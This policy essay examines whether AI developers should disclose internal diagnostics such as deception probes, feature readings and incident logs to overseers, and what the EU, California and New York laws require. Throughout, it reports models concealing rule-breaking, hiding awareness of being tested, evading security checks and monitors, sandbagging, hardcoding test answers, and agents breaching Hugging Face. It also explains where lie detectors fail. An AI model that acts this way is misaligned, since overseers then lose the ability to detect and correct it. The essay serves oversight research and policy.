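# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Systems' Internal Diagnostics to Overseers, and How It Could Be Kept Confidential

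## What counts as an internal diagnostic, and who might receive it

Companies that build large AI models take measurements of them that nobody outside the company can repeat. Some come from inside the model's network, some from partly trained versions, and some from records of what the model did when the company's own staff used it. Developers and outside evaluators disagree about how much of this material outsiders should see, which raises the question of whether the law should decide.

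In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer's engineers use a new, unreleased model to write code. Its researchers have built a detector that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether a reply is deceptive. They run it on 10,000 replies and it flags 200, some of which may be false alarms. The team argues about the flagged replies, adjusts the training and carries on, and no regulator, auditor or customer learns that the detector exists.

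In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, or safety document, for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. It has sections on the model covering up wrongdoing and on signs inside the network that the model had registered that it was being tested without saying so. *Section 4a*, a page of third-party notes on the card, records that Anthropic's techniques regularly found internal representations of concealment and rule violation while the model was breaking rules, even where its written reasoning showed no sign of either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a similar account. Outsiders know about these findings because Anthropic published them, and nobody could have discovered them by using the model through its ordinary interface.

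An internal diagnostic is a measurement of an AI system that needs access the public lacks: to the model's internals, its training, its unreleased versions or the developer's internal logs. The criterion is access, so the same exercise can fall on either side of the line. A benchmark score for a model that anyone can rent is not an internal diagnostic, but the same benchmark run on a version from halfway through training is. Facts about how the developer built the model, such as what its training data contained, are not measurements of it, although an overseer may need them to make sense of one. (An overseer is a regulator, or an auditor or evaluator outside the developer, who checks the developer's safety claims.)

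### The main kinds

A large language model is a neural network, a calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. When the network processes text, it computes further numbers, layer by layer, to produce the next word. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with every word.

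The detector in the example is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. They collect replies they know to be honest or deceptive and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, *h*. Then they fit a second list, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the score *w·h + b* is high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones. The probe can then score any new reply, and the developer picks the threshold above which a reply is flagged. A lower threshold might turn the 200 flags into 600 without any change to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that access to activations did not seem to help detect deception that differed from the training examples.

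Developers also read features. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to express the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. According to the notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, describes an automated pipeline that Anthropic used to sample transcripts from the later part of training, flag those where a feature of interest reached its 99th percentile, group them and filter for worrying behaviour. A percentile rule selects the strongest readings whatever their absolute level, so the number of flags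 is weak evidence of how often a model deceives anyone.

Another method is to read the reasoning, known as a chain of thought, that many models write before they answer. Developers monitor it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote openly in its reasoning that it was getting round a security check. Outsiders need permission to read the raw text, and the nonprofit lab Transluce had to negotiate for it, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The method only works if the model writes down the reasoning that would reveal a problem. The testing organisation Apollo Research is to examine whether this happens, among other things, at OpenAI under its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

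Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, partway through training. Tests on these checkpoints show when a behaviour first appeared. OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5. In November 2026 it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sample checkpoints from its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

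Logs of incidents in internal use are another kind of diagnostic. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored use of its long-running model and saw it do things that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests and a new monitor, and then restored limited access. It published an account several weeks later. California has sued OpenAI, and what else such logs contain is now at issue in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The company's logs are the obvious place to check that allegation.

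The oddest kind concerns the system's possible welfare, meaning whether it has interests that could go well or badly. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card has a chapter on this, with automated interviews and "emotion probes" that look for emotion-related patterns in the activations. The company's November 2026 card still included a welfare assessment, as thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anybody can interview a released model, so only the probes and the tests on unreleased versions are internal diagnostics. The interviews are also shaky evidence. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, thezvi warns that what a model writes about its inner life depends heavily on the setting, so its answers in an obvious welfare interview may differ from what it would write elsewhere.

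### Levels of access

How much an outsider could check for itself depends on its access to the system. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the activations and weights. As the paper defines it, the evaluator also gets gradients (numbers that show how a small change inside the network would alter the result) and can retrain the model towards an objective of its own, though the weights may stay on the developer's servers.

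An evaluator with black-box access may query a model before release, sample its checkpoints, read the raw chain of thought and switch off the safety filters, none of which a customer can do.

Charnock and colleagues then define three access levels by combining depth with two other things an evaluator needs, information and time. They match these levels to wording in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

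| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer shares about its own tests | Time | Matching standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, sample checkpoints, read the chain of thought, switch filters on and off | Assertions about the results, including conflicting ones | At least 20 business days | "best practice" |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tune it on custom data, change how it samples words, see word probabilities and filter responses | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
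| AL3 | All of AL2, plus see activations and gradients in full, train with a custom objective, inspect the filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

The paper lists a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but the scheme provides activations only at AL3, not in the AL2 package. An evaluator who wanted to run the deception probe from the opening case would therefore need AL3, the highest level. One who only wanted to know the result might manage with AL1, where the developer already makes assertions about its internal tests. OpenAI once gave METR this sort of assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

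In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. That has begun to change. Under one of the November agreements that thezvi quotes, Goodfire, a company that specialises in reading network internals, will work inside OpenAI to analyse its models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

### What, to whom, when, and who decides

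Arguments about disclosure often conflate four questions: what the developer hands over, who receives it, when they receive it, and whether a law requires it.

In the example, the developer could disclose a conclusion ("we tested for deception and judged the risk acceptable"), a number (200 flags in 10,000 replies at a stated threshold), the raw data (the replies with their scores and perhaps the activations), or the measuring tool itself, with enough access to run it. An overseer can only believe or doubt the conclusion. It can compare the number with the one for last month's model if the threshold is the same. It can judge how many of the 200 flagged replies are deceptive, but it can't tell what the probe missed among the other 9,800 unless it gets those too. It needs the tool to try inputs that the developer did not choose.

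*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sets out who usually gets which kind of access. The developer's own teams have white-box access, third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers, civil society groups and users have only black-box access. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, do not fit this pattern well, and their terms vary a good deal. The recipient's powers matter as much as its access. A regulator might fine the developer over the 200 flags, but an evaluator cannot, and it may have been chosen by the company it is examining. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

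The public could also receive diagnostics, but it is useful to call that publication and to keep "disclosure" for giving information to an overseer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company shows evaluators some safety information that it does not publish, because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, makes a similar distinction between information for everyone and sensitive information for trusted groups, including government.

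The Transluce pilot shows how much disclosure to overseers can differ from publication. Transluce's staff will work with at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, and the agreement bars them from publishing any results on it. The complete, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under terms like these, only a handful of outsiders would ever know about the 200 flags. Publication can also be partial. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company redacts, and the report covers one model named only as "Model 2".

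Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that safety testing just before a launch comes too late. Its example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught it. The engineers in the opening case are already using their model, and a report on launch day would miss that period. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from use in its staff's agentic tools until it had been through a 24-hour alignment test, according to *Section 4a*, and a rule could require the probe reading at that point. But the model may change a lot before release, so an early reading may describe a version that customers never use.

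Finally, disclosure can be voluntary or required. Embedded access has so far come by agreement. thezvi remarks that no one was forcing OpenAI to sign its November deals, while ITPro puts more weight on political pressure, since OpenAI linked the deals to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies to work with independent assessors. In 2024, NTIA found that the documents developers published about their models varied so much that readers could not tell whether a company was withholding information or did not have it. NTIA judged this less useful for accountability than standard, regular disclosure. Under a voluntary system, the developer in the example would have most reason to withhold its probe's results when the probe flagged a lot.

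Almost any combination of these answers is possible. A statute could require the developer to give a regulator the flag rate within days of first internal use, with nothing published. Or a company could voluntarily let an embedded evaluator run the probe for six weeks and publish a redacted paragraph the following spring. A strong objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to the other.

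Supporters of a legal duty to disclose argue that only developers have seen the evidence behind their safety claims, so overseers have to take the company's word unless they receive that evidence early and in a standard form. Opponents answer that this evidence contains trade secrets, security details and private data that could leak once outsiders hold it, and that companies that must report every worrying measurement have a reason to stop measuring.

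## What internal measurements reveal and how often they mislead

The case for a disclosure duty assumes that a developer's internal diagnostics contain something an overseer could not learn by using the model. Researchers have tested this assumption on several kinds of audit and found that internals add very little to one common kind and a great deal to another. A lie detector that is almost perfect on familiar lies can also do no better than chance on unfamiliar ones.

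### Which audits need the model's internals

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a November 2026 paper by Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho, tests the assumption directly. The researchers varied an auditor's access to the model, its data (how many queries it can make or transcripts it can study) and its compute, which they measured as the size of the probe the auditor trains. They did this for three audit tasks and ran every combination 64 times. Access started at the model's output and moved inward, first to the scores or word probabilities behind the output and then to the activations in successive hidden (intermediate) layers.

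The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, such as the loan approval rates of men and women. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while extra access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. Someone checking a lender for this discrimination would do better to ask for more queries than for activations.

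In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different query, picked to look plausible. Goyal, Cen and Ho scored the auditor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. When the auditor saw only a yes-or-no output, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute the auditor had. Access to the numerical score behind the output raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the first hidden layer by 0.05, and the middle layer by almost nothing.

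Those gains bring the average to about 0.69, so an auditor with full access would still miss many substitutions, at least on the small budgets included in the average. A developer that swaps answers could also fabricate matching activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho think this is harder to do convincingly over many layers, but the auditor can't rule it out without a cryptographic proof of which computation ran. The classifiers were also tiny, with five numbers as input, and the result may differ for a large language model.

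The third task did use language models, four in all, with between 24 and 72 billion weights each. The transcripts came from a public dataset called Liars' Bench. In each one, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The auditor reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Adding one layer therefore helped more than using thirty times as many transcripts.

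Nearly all of this benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An overseer looking for lies of this kind may therefore need access to only a small part of the network, which would leave much less to keep confidential. Grey-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, can include a limited view of activations, which might be enough. How much the auditor needed internal data also varied by model. From the text of the reply alone, it scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a disclosure rule based on tests with Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral's model too little internal data.

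### Searching for a hidden objective

In all three tasks, the auditor knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples to learn from. Real audits are often less clearly defined. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which they trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training and to conceal this objective when asked. Four teams who had not been told the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, including one with access to the model's weights and training data, but the team that could only query the model did not.

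This is evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from only four teams. The teams that succeeded also had the training data, so the result can't show how much they learnt from the network itself and how much they could have learnt by reading the data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

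The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. All three were black-box tools in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, for example ones that forced the first words of the target's reply. White-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learnt their behaviour from documents and had undergone the milder training against confession, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the tougher training.

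One of the behaviours was a bias against AI regulation. On one version of the model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. The agent did better still with two of the black-box tools, finding the bias in 15 of 16 runs with each.

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the investigator agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In one case, the model under investigation cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have followed the clue. The behaviours were also artificial, and nobody knows whether they are easier or harder to find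 than ones that arise by accident. Even so, the results cast doubt on the assumption that activations are the best thing for an overseer to request. An overseer might learn more from querying the model more freely than ordinary chat windows allow, though the developer would still have to permit it.

But Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game from 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box methods were not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

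### What the outputs of Mythos Preview would have missed

The signs of test awareness in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card are an example of what internal measurements can add. Overseers care about these signs because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a page of third-party notes on the card, gives the results for each turn in Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests:

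| What Anthropic found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness of a test | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Awareness stated in words only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model's written output alone showed awareness in 1.1% of turns. Including the internal signs raises this to 7.6%, about seven times as many. The gap is wider if some of the unclear cases are real.

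The same table shows a weakness in the internal method. In the 1.1% of turns where the model explicitly wrote that it might be in a test, the method found clear internal signs only about a quarter of the time, though anyone reading those turns could have spotted the remark. Either the method also misses many cases elsewhere, or the internal signs and the written remarks reflect somewhat different things.

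The headline figure also depends on what is counted. The notes report that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. That is much higher than the 7% figure for turns, probably because a transcript contains many turns and counts if even one includes such a thought. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that awareness of being tested spiked in tests of shutdown resistance and highly autonomous work, so an average over all the tests understates it where it matters most.

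Anthropic has some evidence from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on whether hidden awareness changes what a model does. Its researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness and reran the behavioural tests. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look a little safer than it was. Another explanation is that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal and the ordinary tests would be fair. thezvi thinks this should not be hard to check.

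Other internal readings in the Mythos Preview card are much harder to interpret. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances and compared readings from its emotion probes with another model's ratings of the emotion in the text. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For one reply, the other model rated the distress expressed in the text at 1.2 out of 10, while activations linked to depression were two standard deviations above their average.

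These probes respond to the idea of an emotion, even in a fictional character, so an overseer who received only the second number might misread it as a sign that the model was hiding its misery. The model had been writing about something like resistance, which it said was not quite distress. Anthropic also found features for faking and concealment in some of these replies, but they clustered where the model described "performing contentment" and may only reflect those words. The company does not treat the readings as evidence for or against any real experience. When a model's internal readings disagree with its text, the disagreement needs explaining, but the readings aren't always more accurate than the text.

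### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

The AUROC of 0.98 in the study by Goyal, Cen and Ho was for lies of the kind the probe was trained on. They also tested the same probes on three other kinds, in which a model claims not to know an answer because the user has said he means harm, changes its answer under similar pressure, or says the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the maximum data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers, it was 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, both no better than guessing.

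More training data usually made this slightly worse, and more access did the same for the changed answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the probes had partly learnt to detect the order to deceive. When a model has been told to lie, its activations may carry traces of the instruction, and a probe can score well by detecting them. A model that lies without being told to has no such instruction, and a safety regulator is most likely to worry about those lies.

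*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports the same problem. Its detector scored 0.94 on a small Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one, but these scores combined two kinds of deceptive replies. The detector was almost perfect on those that followed an instruction and barely worked on spontaneous ones. The combined scores were accurate, but they would have badly misled an overseer who received them without the breakdown.

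One possible answer is to train a separate probe for each kind of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests this approach on 16 kinds of lie, using artificial test sets. Some specialised probes were excellent, with an AUROC of 0.999 for evasion and 0.989 for forgery. But only 8 of the 16 ranked among the top three probes for the kind of lie they were meant to detect. An auditor also has to guess in advance which lies the model might tell.

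Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Telling FIBS*, they argue that earlier probes failed because researchers trained simple detectors on narrow data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and used them to train larger probes that read many words and several layers at once. Each transcript shows whether its final statement is false. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could detect from the transcript.

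In the most striking test, two models deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Their transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell which model is lying, however much it queries the transcript. The probe scored 0.995 and caught 94% of the false denials, while wrongly flagging 3% of the true ones. This result is among the field's best arguments for internal access.

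The results varied more across all eight models with hidden goals. AUROC was above 0.90 on five, a little over 0.80 on two, and 0.63 on one. The researchers had trained one of the eight to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of this model's false denials when a business customer asked about the goal, but only 2% when a free user asked.

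Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it deals with free users. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so by their definition the probe may have been right. But an overseer who tested only the free version to find out whether the model had a hidden goal would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

A simpler measurement did about as well on these eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and to denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. This method requires word probabilities, which an evaluator can get with grey-box access, but not activations. It isn't a full substitute, because the probes did better in tests where models carried out secret side tasks.

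### Rare lies and false alarms

Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms, because lies are rare. Suppose a developer uses a probe that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, the probe will flag 95 lies and 999 honest replies, so only about 9% of its flags will be right.

In general, if a share *p* of the replies are lies, the probe catches a share *r* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the honest replies, then the share of flags that are right is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same probe gives very different results as *p* changes:

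| Lies in 100,000 replies | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The top row matches how researchers usually build their test sets. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, used equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts. The bottom rows are closer to real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that monitoring of internal use caught the model getting round safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 completions (0.01%). This behaviour is not lying, and monitoring may have missed some of it, but the figure gives an idea of how rare serious misbehaviour can be.

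The 1,094 flags are still useful, because reviewers who read the flagged replies would find 95 of the 100 lies without going through the other 98,906 replies. But treating the number of flags as the number of lies would overstate it by a factor of more than ten, and a headline such as "Our model may have deceived users 1,094 times" would be terrible for the company.

An overseer who knows the error rates can correct for this. In the opening example of the previous section, the developer's probe flagged 200 replies out of 10,000. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, about 100 of those flags are false alarms. The other 100 or so are real lies, and since the probe misses 5% of lies, the best estimate of the total is 106. But if it wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, about 200 false alarms are expected, and the best estimate is that the model never lied. A difference of one percentage point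 in an error rate, which the developer might not even report, therefore changes the estimate from 106 lies to none.

### What should accompany a reported number

A flag count therefore needs to come with error rates, measured at the threshold the developer actually used. An AUROC can't replace them because it averages over every possible threshold. In one of the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probe and the best text monitor had similar AUROCs, 0.987 and 0.977. But when they set both kinds of detector to a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, a probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor run by another large model, Kimi K3.

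Developers also need to report the sample size behind each error rate. If a developer tested its probe on 100 honest replies and got one false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be almost zero or above 5%. If only 1 in 1,000 replies is a lie, the probe could be anywhere from very reliable to nearly useless.

An overseer also needs details of the validation set, the labelled examples on which the developer measured those rates. These include which kinds of lie it contained, whether the model was instructed to tell them, which version of the model produced them, and who decided what counted as a lie. Ideally the overseer would get the results for each kind of lie separately, or the examples themselves. Hollinsworth and colleagues used an AI model to check their labels and estimated that 0.74% were wrong. If a similar share of the "honest" examples are really lies, labelling mistakes could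 account for most of a measured false-alarm rate of 1%. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry about Anthropic's tests. The models that judge the results come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may only mean that they share assumptions.

The developer should also say how it chose the threshold and explain any change. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs on the test data so that exactly 1% of the harmless steps would trigger it. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but no developer can promise the same rate on new traffic, and the researchers warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. It would also help to know how many probes the developer tried. Goyal, Cen and Ho make clear that some of their charts show the best of 64 runs. A company that reported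 its best run without saying so would make its detector look better than it is.

Finally, the developer should give the number's denominator and describe what it includes. Fewer than 0.01% of completions could mean a handful of incidents, or up to 1,000 if there were 10 million completions. The Mythos Preview figures show that it also matters whether the developer counted turns or whole transcripts, and whether it examined all of them or only those most likely to contain problems.

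These details help an overseer interpret a probe only while the probe still measures what it did at validation. A measurement can stop tracking what it once measured if a developer uses it as a training target. If the flags fall from 200 to 20 after such training, the model may have become more honest or the probe may have stopped working, so the developer should disclose the training and validate the probe again.

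## What laws require developers to report, and the secrecy they grant

None of the statutes discussed below mentions probes or the error rates needed to interpret them. Legislators have mostly required developers to send regulators summaries of their own risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and the developers decide how much detail to include. The European Union can demand much more, though mainly about models that are already on the market. California asks about models in internal use but accepts a summary. A bill in the US Congress would let auditors see almost everything they need, but its terms could stop them from taking any of that material away with them.

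### The European Union's power to demand data

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

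A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. A developer that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day it releases the model. The report describes how the developer ran and scored its safety evaluations, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. Signatories also agree to deadlines for first reporting a serious incident, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

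Suppose the developer in the opening example had used its deception probe in one of these evaluations. The probe flagged 200 of 10,000 replies, so a random sample of five would contain no flagged replies about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). The code partly allows for this by requiring the developer to add any samples that matter for understanding a risk and by letting the AI Office ask for a larger random set. But the developer judges which samples matter, and the AI Office has to know that a larger set is worth asking for.

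The Commission also has powers that do not depend on the code. Article 91 lets it request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access through an API (the interface programs use to query a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

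Article 92 doesn't mention activations or weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them. The Commission could therefore probably demand the probe, all 10,000 scores and the chance to try new inputs. It would need a good reason, because Article 78 limits authorities to data strictly necessary for their work.

Article 78 also requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets and source code, store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential material with regulators in other countries only if a confidentiality arrangement is in place.

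Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing an information request, giving a misleading answer or denying access to its model. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its information requests, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it has asked for.

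The main gap is timing. The duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and the engineers in the example were already using their model before its release. Signatories of the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but they submit the full Model Report at release. If the company never sold the model and used it only for its own research, the AI Office might have no clear right to the probe results.

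### California's summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, does cover internal use. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if certain kinds of model behaviour could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These behaviours include helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control.

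Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The developer in the example would have to mention its probe only if it had used the results to assess a risk on that scale, and even then one sentence might be enough. It could not claim to have found no signs of deception, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it could probably leave out the 200 flags, and it would have no duty to report the false-alarm rate that an official would need to interpret them.

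Developers get a lot of secrecy in return for these modest disclosures. The Office of Emergency Services may show the internal-use summaries only to staff with a specific need to see them. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request state documents. The Legislature's stated reason is that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. State officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

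From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. So few companies train models of this size that readers may be able to guess which company had a given incident. If the office removes enough detail to prevent this, the report may contain little more than the number of incidents.

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law gives the state no routine right to see the original. An official who suspected that a company had redacted an embarrassing result as a "trade secret" would need another legal power to check.

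Only large developers face SB 53's penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller companies with a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Did the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

Goyal, Cen and Ho claim that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger reporting under SB 53. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

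| Kind of incident | What SB 53 also requires | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | On the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Perhaps a loss of control, but no known injury |
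| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Must happen outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and show materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

The claim therefore depends on the rule about deception. The exception for tests covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the exercise as an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". A hacking test isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exception may not cover the breach.

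Whether OpenAI had to report the event depends on whether the agents deceived the company or simply got past its barriers, and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If they hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors, there is a reasonable argument that the company had to report it. Goyal, Cen and Ho are probably right, but the definition leaves more doubt than their claim suggests. The evidence that would settle the question is in OpenAI's logs, and the company is the first to decide whether an event meets the definition.

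The state could also have learned of the breach another way. If OpenAI assessed what the breach meant for the catastrophic risk of using its models internally, it had to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment. The summary might have arrived months after the breach, and it would have given much less detail than an incident report.

Small differences in a law's wording can determine which incidents companies must report. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might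 have missed the event that prompted it. A better definition of a reportable incident would depend on what the model did to people or systems outside the test, regardless of what the developer intended the test to measure.

### New York, Illinois and two bills on auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers less time to report an incident. They will have 72 hours to notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to describe the incident but need not report the measurements behind it.

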